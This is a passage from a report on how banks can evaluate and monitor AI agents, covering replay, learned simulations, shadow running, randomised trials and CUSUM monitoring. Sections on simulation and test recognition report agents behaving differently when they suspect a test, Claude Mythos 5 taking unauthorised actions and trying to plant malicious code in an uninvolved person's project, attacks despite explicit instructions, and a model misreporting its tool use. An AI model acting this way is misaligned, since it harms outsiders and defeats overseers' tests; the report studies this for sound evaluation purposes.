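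*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested the assumption on agents that repair software. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One model worked on a task from start to finish. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the software environment from scratch and repeated the model's actions up to a point 30% or 70% of the way through the run. From there, either the other model took over (a swap) or the same model continued (a control). The controls show how much a run would change even without a new model.

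The study had about 900 runs, including 717 continuations that Gonuguntla compared with the original. Only one of the 11,702 actions repeated in the rebuilt environment returned a different status code, so any later differences came from the models and the software running them.

After an early swap, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of cases when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. The corresponding figures for the controls were 35% and 6%. The next table shows how much of the original record remained valid, measured as the share of the recorded actions after the swap that came before the first difference.

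| Model taking over | Point of the swap | Record still valid after a swap | Record still valid in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Larger | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Smaller | 30% | 8% | 74% |
| Smaller | 70% | 39% | 86% |

An evaluator who replayed the record after an early swap would mostly be judging the new model in situations it never reached. These figures probably overstate the practical difference, because the study compared commands character by character. An agent that reads the same two files in a different order counts as having diverged. The controls allow for some of this, but two models may also have different habits that don't affect the result.

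Results changed less often than actions. Swapping models turned failure into success or success into failure five times, which never happened in the 359 controls. But the five changes came from only three tasks. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change a task's result, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three tasks changing only in the swaps.

Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict the result of each swap by checking whether the model taking over had solved the same task on its own. The predictions were right for 97% to 100% of swaps, but only because almost every run failed. They missed all three successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five.

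These five cases are too few to measure how often replay gives the wrong answer. Both models were small and compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and they solved only 0% to 3% of tasks in their original runs. The study shows that replay relies on invalid situations, but it doesn't show that replay would rank two capable agents in the wrong order.

### Different results from the same settings

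The controls also showed that the same agent often fails to reproduce its earlier run. Gonuguntla set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next word, so a repeated run should be identical. Yet the smaller model departed from its earlier run in 90% to 96% of controls, and the larger one in about half.

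A likely cause is rounding. Servers process several requests together, and the grouping can change the order of the calculations and therefore the last digits of the results. If two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later action may then differ. The two models used different compressed number formats, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model.

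A logged run is therefore one of several that the same agent might have produced, even at temperature zero. Gonuguntla compared the code changes from the controls with the originals and found an average similarity of 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger, where 1 means identical text. Predictions of another model's work from the logs scored between 0 and 0.11.

### Learning a simulation from the records

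Liu and colleagues' method, ADWM, learns from old trajectories how the environment responds to actions, and then lets the new agent act in this simulation, without using weights. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. After each action, it refines random noise step by step into a prediction of the next observation. An adapter converts the prediction into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the process repeats. A separate part of the model predicts the final score.

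The tests of ADWM covered question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They compared versions of an agent that differed in quality because 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions had been replaced with random ones. ADWM's ranking of these versions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average was −0.61 for importance sampling and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator.

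Most of these correlations rest on only five versions of one agent, and the 95% interval for one household agent runs from −0.91 to 1. Distinguishing an agent from a randomly acting version of itself is also easier than choosing between two competent agents. The estimated success rates themselves were far from the true rates, as the results for another household agent show.

| Share of random actions | Success rate estimated by ADWM | True success rate |
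|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.2% | 25.0% |
| 25% | 78.9% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 78.9% | 5.6% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 77.8% | 0.0% |

ADWM's rank correlation for this agent was 0.80, but its estimated success rates for the agent's versions differed by less than 3 points, while the true rates differed by 25. With different random seeds, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1. A bank that relied on ADWM's estimates and required a 75% success rate would have approved a version that never succeeded.

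ADWM steers each predicted observation towards ones that make the new agent's later actions more probable, which is also hard to justify. A customer's reply to a given message shouldn't depend on what the sender is likely to do next, and importance sampling relies on this assumption. The steering did help with ranking in the shopping task, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30, but this doesn't show that it made the simulated pages more realistic.

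### Comparing meanings instead of exact words

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, keeps the weights but no longer compares exact wording. It converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Human graders have scored the old model's answers, and a judge model scores both the old answers and a new set from the model under evaluation. OTROPE then chooses weights for the old answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. The estimate is

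judge's average on the new answers + Σ vᵢ × (human grade − judge grade) on the old answers

where the weights vᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose a judge overrates short answers by 2 points out of 100 and long ones by 10. The old model's answers were 80% short, and the new model's are 30% short. If the judge gives the new model an average of 85, an unweighted correction based on the old answers subtracts 3.6 points and gives 81.4. Reweighting the correction to match the new mix subtracts 7.6 points and gives the correct figure of 77.4.

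Xiang and colleagues used OTROPE to estimate how often people preferred one model's answers to those of its rivals. Its average errors ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points, compared with 6.5 to 13 for the doubly robust estimator and 26 to 41 for importance sampling. OTROPE's advantage depends partly on the embedding. With a simpler one based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator did slightly better than OTROPE in one of four comparisons and equally well in another.

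OTROPE still requires overlap, but in meaning, which is much easier to achieve. It also assumes the judge makes similar errors on texts with similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues warn that texts differing only in a negation may have similar embeddings but very different consequences. The same may be true of payment instructions that differ only in the amount. OTROPE was designed for single answers, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The bank also has to run the new model to get its answers, which is simple for a memo but not for an agent that needs replies from a customer.

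### Evaluating a few coarse choices

Landesberg and Narayan suggest that off-policy evaluation may remain usable for short outputs, nearly identical systems and choices between tools. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes reasoning about high-level features of an agent's actions instead of individual words. A bank could record only whether its agent refunded the customer, refused or passed the case to staff, and ignore how the agent phrased its reply. Each option would then appear many times in the records.

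Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried this with an agent that gave health advice to seven students, who rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae reduced each action to two choices: which tool to use (web search, code, email or none) and whether to answer briefly or in detail. With so few options, extreme weights were rare, and capping the weights at 50 affected at most 0.29% of cases.

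Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). This order depends on how the overall score weights its components. Never using a tool scored slightly higher on user satisfaction, and it also scored higher on an unweighted measure of tool success and engagement.

The averages also hid differences between users. For those with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered both estimated satisfaction and the unweighted measure. But the study divided its seven users into four groups, so at least one group was a single person, and the results are weak evidence about health coaching. A bank could make the same kind of calculation from its own, much larger records.

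Grouping an agent's actions into a few broad options leaves two problems unsolved. The first is that the same option may not work equally well for both agents. If the new agent writes better search queries, the old agent's searches are a poor guide to what "web search" would achieve for the new one. Ozolcer and Bae avoided this by keeping the underlying model the same and evaluating only the rule that chose between options. A bank could use their approach to test a new rule for passing complaints to staff, but not to test a new model.

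Longer runs also reduce the effective sample size. In the earlier example with 1,000 complaints, a single choice between a refund and staff reduced it to 39% of the records. If each run contained five independent choices like that one, it would fall to 0.39⁵, or 0.9%, which is about nine of the 1,000 runs. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately, which avoids multiplying the ratios but ignores how one turn affects later ones. They make no claim about the value of a policy over a whole conversation.

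They also had to estimate the probability of each choice from the logs, and their estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. A bank can avoid this error by having its agent record the probability of each option when it chooses. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, those probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the records lack overlap. The bank would then have to vary some choices at random to be able to estimate from its records what the alternatives would have achieved.

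## Simulations, shadow running and randomised trials

If a bank can't tell from old records how a new agent would perform, it has to run the agent and collect new evidence. The table lists four ways to do this, from least to most realistic. The later methods leave less uncertainty but take longer, and the last two expose customers to the agent's mistakes.

| Method | What the agent does | What the bank can measure | What stays unknown |
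|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Acts in an artificial environment | Results of complete runs in that environment | Whether real customers and systems would respond in the same way |
| Shadow running | Proposes actions on live cases, which nobody carries out | The quality of each proposal | What the actions would have led to |
| Staged release | Acts on a small share of live cases | Real results, including large problems | Small differences from the existing system |
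| Randomised trial | Acts on live cases assigned by chance | The average difference in results | Rare failures, and how later versions will perform |

### Simulated customers

A simulation gives the agent copies of the bank's systems and a customer played by a script or a second language model, as in Bank-World. The tester can repeat a task many times, create rare situations and check every account afterwards. A simulated customer can also reply to what the new agent wrote, unlike the customer in an old record.

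Simulation results are reliable only to the extent that simulated customers resemble real ones. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of complaints from customers who explain their problem clearly and 50% of complaints from those who don't. If 90% of simulated customers are clear but only half of real customers are, the agent will resolve 86% of complaints in simulation and 70% in practice. Running another 10,000 simulations would make the estimate of 86% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 70%. The bank could change the mix of simulated customers to match its records, but this corrects only for the differences it has measured.

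### Tests built from real conversations

A tester can avoid inventing customers by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a conversation between a user and an earlier model, deletes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI uses the rate of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

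Once the new model is in use, they apply the same grader to its real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts. This backtests the simulation, although against a judge model's grades rather than ground truth. The backtest covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed most.

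The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation on its own production conversations, so any remaining difference from its production rates had to come from the test set-up. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the production set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Before relying on a simulation of a new agent, a bank can make the same check by simulating its current agent, whose live failure rates it already knows.

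Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on the state of other systems, and letting an untested agent change those systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used by OpenAI's staff. A third model received a real and a simulated continuation of each run and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

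However, a simulated response can look real and still be wrong. If an account holds $430, a simulated balance of $340 looks just as plausible but may lead the agent to a different decision.

The method also tests only one reply at a time, in conversations that an earlier model helped to create, so it can't show how a user and the new model would adapt to each other over many turns. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they were studying ChatGPT conversations, not agents that move money.

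### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify runs as real use or tests. It classified 99% to 100% of runs from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations rebuilt from production traffic. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

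Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real cases but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of simulated runs, it will break the rule in only 2% of those runs. If a later version suspects a test in 95% of runs, the measured rate will fall to 0.25%, even though the agent still breaks the rule in 5% of real cases. Suspicion can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a training run in which suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of the model.

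An agent can also behave worse when it doubts that its surroundings are real. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

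Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run for the institute. They condensed the record into a summary, like those agents use to continue long tasks, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. The model then continued with simulated tools, so its actions did not reach the internet. In separate runs, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person. Because they changed only the summary, they could attribute consistent differences between the replays to the added facts.

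With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But the facts didn't make it attack less often, and it attacked in every replay with 16 added facts. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays (95% interval 3% to 31%). Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. Asking an agent whether it understands a rule therefore tells a validator little about whether it will follow the rule during a long task.

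The replays did not show whether newer models are safer. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they behaved better because they were safer or because they suspected a test. Searching a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion may not settle this, since Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of runs but identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

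GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% figure may not apply to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the replays for a similar reason. They still recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence, even when the model suspects a simulation. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 was wrong about the people it targeted. Good conduct by a model that recognises the test is much weaker evidence.

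### Shadow running

In shadow running, an agent proposes actions on live cases while staff handle the same cases as usual, without seeing the proposals. The cases are too recent to appear in the agent's training data, and they reflect the bank's actual mix of cases. The agent's mistakes do not affect customers.

Experts can judge whether the agent's first proposal was reasonable. But as with old records, the customer responds to what the employee did, so the bank never learns what the agent's proposal would have led to.

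In shadow running, testers can ask the agent for a new proposal at every step, each time showing it what the employee actually did. But this tests the agent only in situations that the employee created. Suppose the agent makes an error in 2% of steps in those situations, but in 20% of steps after its first error when it works alone. Over 20 steps, it would average 0.4 errors per case in shadow running and about 1.0 working alone.

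Tools impose a similar limit. The agent can safely look up a balance, but if it proposes a hold on the account, the bank must either end the run there or invent the system's response, which makes the rest of the run a simulation.

An agent's proposal can match the staff's decision and still be wrong, because staff make mistakes too. If the agent and staff differ on 150 of 1,000 cases, experts can review those 150 without knowing which action was the agent's. They should also review a random sample of the other 850, since the agent and staff may have made the same mistake.

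Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used shadow running to check how people responded to an AI tool called AI Consult. The tool reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red warning if it finds a serious problem. Penda gave it to about half of its clinicians and ran it invisibly for the rest, logging the warnings they would have seen (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

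Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check still produced a red warning. After a month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings than among those who didn't. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring them. They began coaching clinicians to use the tool, and the share fell substantially. Penda used the shadow log as the baseline for this comparison, but the log couldn't show whether patients recovered better.

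### Staged release

A bank can next let the agent act on a small share of cases, such as 1%, and increase the share if no serious problem appears. This lets the bank observe the real consequences of the agent's actions, including those of a long series of actions, while limiting how many customers a bad agent can affect.

In the early stages, the bank can detect only large problems. If staff fail on 2% of cases and the agent has handled its first 1,000 cases, the agent's failure rate must be at least about 3.5% for the bank to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent is worse.

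If the bank gives the agent simple complaints first, or compares this month's results with last month's, any difference may come from the cases rather than the agent. Assigning cases to the agent at random avoids this and makes each stage a small randomised trial.

### How many cases a trial needs

In a randomised trial, the bank randomly assigns each case to the new agent or to an alternative, such as staff or the old agent. Apart from luck, the two groups of cases, called arms, differ only in who handled them, so the difference in their results estimates the agent's effect. The bank doesn't need to know how any single customer would have responded in the other arm.

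Suppose each arm has n cases and both failure rates are close to p. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

A test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To pass it 80% of the time, the true difference d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d², which statisticians usually round to

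n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² per arm

If the bank hopes to reduce failures from 2% to 1.5%, the average p is 0.0175 and d is 0.005. The rule gives 16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 ÷ 0.000025, or about 11,000 cases per arm.

| Failure rate now | Failure rate with the new agent | Cases needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 920 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,400 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 11,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 75,000 |
| 2% | 1.9% | 306,000 |

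A trial is therefore practical for common failures and large improvements, but much less practical for comparing two agents that rarely fail.

### When one arm affects the other

The comparison also assumes that how one case is handled doesn't affect the results of another. Statisticians call such an effect interference. For example, a customer may deal with the agent on Monday and an employee on Tuesday, so both arms contribute to the same result. Two trading agents that buy the same share can also change the price the other pays.

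Shared queues can reverse the result of a trial. Suppose staff working without the agent fail on 2.0% of complaints. During the trial, the agent passes its hard cases to the same staff, who become overloaded and fail on 2.6% of the complaints in their own arm. If 2.2% of the complaints in the agent's arm fail, the agent will appear to reduce failures by 0.4 percentage points, even though both arms did worse than staff alone would have done.

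The usual remedy is to randomise larger units that affect each other less, such as whole branches. This reduces the effective sample size, because cases from the same branch tend to have similar results. With m cases per branch and a correlation of ρ between two cases from the same branch, the number of cases needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a bank assigns 20 branches with 1,000 cases each, and the intracluster correlation ρ is only 0.005. The design effect is about 6, so the 20,000 cases carry as much information as about 3,300 independent ones.

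### Developers with and without AI

METR's trials of AI coding tools show why a bank might want randomised evidence even when users are confident about a tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

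These results are for tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the original developers, AI reduced the time by an estimated 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which METR attributes partly to a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none.

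Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose 100 tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. The average saving is 30%. If developers keep half of the second group out of the trial, the measured saving will be 22.5%.

Time also became harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

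A bank will face the same problem if it waits until its staff depend on an agent or it no longer employs enough people to do the work without one. It can avoid this by sending a small random share of cases to staff from the start.

### Better ratings without clearly better health

The Penda rollout also randomised which clinicians in each clinic received AI Consult. Korom and colleagues, who included staff of Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%.

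When Penda later phoned patients, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of this size. That would take about 25,000 patients in each group, even if their results were independent, and Penda had follow-up data for fewer than 8,000 in each.

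A smaller trial, which began days after the first study ended, measured patients' outcomes more thoroughly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit, and experts reviewed each reported problem. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

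| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the arms had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% of the other patients. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

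As in the earlier study, experts rated clinicians' work more highly when the clinicians had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Several things could explain why patients' results didn't clearly improve as well. The raters worked from written notes, and a tool that criticises notes may improve them more than it improves the care. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool, so there was little room for better decisions to improve this measure. Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed, though the experts considered 92% of those warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

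The trial may also have missed a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They expected each clinician to see about 90 patients and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. With these assumptions, the rule of 16 gives 7,100 patients, or 7,900 after allowing for 10% dropout, somewhat fewer than their target of 9,000. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 33,000 patients before allowing for dropout. They cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients for detecting modest changes in rarer events such as hospitalisation and death.

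Interference was possible too, since clinicians in both arms worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned. A configuration error briefly gave some of the control arm access to the tool. Both problems would tend to make the arms more alike and hide part of any benefit.

The trial tested GPT-4o as an adviser to clinicians who made the final decisions, so it provides little evidence about an agent that acts alone. Enrolment ended in July 2025, and the results appeared about 11 months later. A bank that receives 2,000 complaints a week would need 11 weeks just to enrol the 22,000 cases needed to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%. If it changed the model, the prompt or the tools during that time, the result would be an average over different agents.

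## Monitoring the results of deployed agents

A randomised trial measures an agent for a few weeks or months. Afterwards, the developer may update the model, customers may bring new kinds of problem, and the agent's tools may change. Outcome-based monitoring means tracking what follows an agent's actions in live use and responding when the rate of bad results rises. The bank might then investigate, require staff to approve more of the agent's actions, or go back to an earlier version.

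Monitoring the results of deployed agents is the closest equivalent to counting VaR exceptions. A trading loss appears in the bank's books by the next evening whether or not anyone reports it, but the bank learns of many agent failures only if somebody notices and reports them.

### Five signals and what they miss

A bank's customer-service agent might handle 5,000 cases a day, answering questions, refunding fees, replacing cards and blocking suspicious payments. The table lists five signals the bank can watch and roughly how long each takes to appear.

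| Signal | What it captures | How late it arrives | What never appears in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Actions that someone later undid, such as a wrongly blocked card | Hours to weeks | Errors in the customer's favour, and charges nobody checks |
| Complaints | Harm that a customer noticed and thought worth reporting | Days to months | Customers who give up, leave the bank or don't know about the error |
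| Human overrides | Proposed actions that a reviewer rejected | Minutes to hours | Cases without a review, and errors the reviewer overlooked |
| Losses | Money the bank lost, including compensation | Weeks to months | Errors that cost only the customer |
| Incidents | Serious events, such as sending data to the wrong person | At once, or whenever someone discovers them | Events that nobody connects with the agent |

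Complaints depend most on the customer's willingness to report. According to Mortgage Soup's *The silent majority*, 42% of people in a 2025 survey had experienced some frustration with a financial provider in the past year, but only 12% said they always complain to the company. These figures are only a rough guide, because Mortgage Soup is a trade publication and a frustration is not always an error. Finding out what went wrong takes more time. The Payments Association's *The banking complaints conundrum* cites UK regulatory data from 2024 in which firms resolved only 46% of complaints within three days.

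The delay can be much longer for losses. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that banks learn whether a card payment was fraudulent only after days or weeks, when customers report it, and that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. If the agent wrongly unblocks a stolen card today, the loss may not appear in the monitoring figures for months.

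Some firms also treat a customer's silence as success. An Intercom support engineer explained in *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?* that a conversation with Fin, the company's customer-service agent, counts as resolved if the customer leaves without asking anything more. A user's post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if they phone or email three days later. A bank can reduce this error by linking each customer's contacts across channels, though it will still miss unresolved problems when the customer never comes back.

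### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

These signals all suffer from selective observation. The bank learns the results of only some cases, and those cases differ from the rest. Lenders have this problem with rejected applicants, and doctors have it with diagnostic tests. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes how a test result can affect whether a patient has a biopsy. If doctors mostly order biopsies after positive results, they seldom find out which negative results were wrong.

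The cure is to audit a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged. Over 20 days the agent handles 100,000 cases. The five signals flag 2,000 of them, and investigators find that 600 were real failures. The other 1,400 include, for example, customers who complained about a refusal that was correct. Reviewers then examine a random 1% of the remaining 98,000 cases, or 980, and find 5 failures. The estimated number of hidden failures is

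5 ÷ 980 × 98,000 = 500

Five is a small count, so the estimate is imprecise. If failures occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 5 is about 1.6 to 11.7, which corresponds to 160 to 1,170 hidden failures.

| | Flagged cases only | With the audit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 600 | 1,100 | 760 to 1,770 |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Share of failures that the signals caught | unknown | 55% | 34% to 79% |

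Auditing 4% of the unflagged cases would cost four times as much. If it found 20 failures, the estimate would still be 500, but the range would narrow to between 310 and 770.

The audit also protects the bank from misreading a trend. If customers find it harder to complain, flagged failures might fall from 600 to 400 while hidden ones rise from 500 to 700. The signals would show a one-third improvement even though the agent had not changed. Similarly, an expert quoted in MoneyWeek's *The number of investment and pension complaints has dropped* says a fall in complaints to UK investment firms might reflect misreporting, quicker fixes or customers who had lost faith in complaining.

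Reviewers need the agent's full trajectory and the account records, because the customer may sound satisfied in their last message even if the agent made a mistake. If the bank uses a judge model for the audit, it also has to correct for that model's errors.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The bank now has a steady supply of cases with known results, and needs a rule for deciding when the failure rate has risen. A monthly comparison is simple but slow, and it can split a bad run between two months. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, updates a running score after every case. It works as follows:

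1. Choose the normal failure rate, p₀, and the higher rate to detect, p₁. Here they are 1% and 2%.
2. Start the score at 0.
3. After a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 0.693.
4. After a success, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is −0.0102.
5. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
6. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a limit, h.

It takes about 68 successes to cancel one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the score therefore tends to drift back to 0, and at 2% it climbs by an average of

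0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039 per case

Resetting the score at 0 matters because a long good period would otherwise build up credit that hid a later decline.

The limit, h, determines how often the chart raises false alarms. By the theory in *E-detectors* (2022), setting h at ln(100,000), or 11.5, guarantees an average of at least 100,000 cases between false alarms. At 0.0039 per case, the chart takes about 2,900 cases to reach 11.5. If reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen cases a day, the bank will detect the rise after about two months.

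This guaranteed limit is very cautious. A standard approximation suggests that its false alarms would be tens of millions of cases apart. To get one false alarm per 100,000 cases, the bank could lower the limit to about 5.4, which would cut the average delay to 1,200 cases, or 24 days. The next table compares the two approaches, with a separate chart designed for each rise.

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Delay with the guaranteed limit | Delay with a tuned limit |
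|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10,500 cases (210 days) | 3,300 cases (66 days) |
| 2% | 2,900 cases (58 days) | 1,200 cases (24 days) |
| 3% | 870 cases (17 days) | 440 cases (9 days) |
| 5% | 280 cases (6 days) | 170 cases (3 days) |

With 5,000 cases a day, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% means 50 more failures every day. The bank would have about 1,200 extra failures before the tuned chart raised an alarm, and 2,900 before the guaranteed one did. Any delay in learning the result of each case would add to both totals. Harms too rare to show up in a failure rate need a different approach.

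At 50 reviews a day, reviewing 100,000 cases takes more than five years. A bank willing to investigate one false alarm every 10,000 cases (200 days) would detect the rise after about 670 cases (13 days).

The chart is sensitive to the normal failure rate the bank assumes. After finding failures in 1% of 4,400 reviewed cases, the bank has a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.3% for the true rate. If the true rate was 1.3% all along, the tuned chart would raise an alarm about once every 9,000 cases, even though the agent had not changed.

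An overall rate can also hide a problem that affects only some customers. If failures double among a tenth of customers, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, and the score still drifts downwards. Feng and colleagues suggest that monitoring subgroups separately is more sensitive, but it takes more data, and running several charts produces more false alarms.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied the chart to births at a hospital in Bristol to detect a rise in the share of newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers, the normal rate was 0.60%, and the rate in 2005 was 0.81%. The chart raised alarms at the 755th and 1,387th births that year. They had chosen a low limit to detect problems quickly, so the chart would raise a false alarm about every 1,730 births. With nearly 2,000 births that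 year, one of the two alarms could easily have been false. They advise checking the data for errors before looking for a cause.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

If a bank instead runs an ordinary significance test on its accumulated results every week and acts when the p-value falls below 5%, its chance of a false alarm will exceed 5%, because that rate holds only for a single test at a time fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 checks it is about 37%. If the bank continues for long enough, a false alarm is practically certain.

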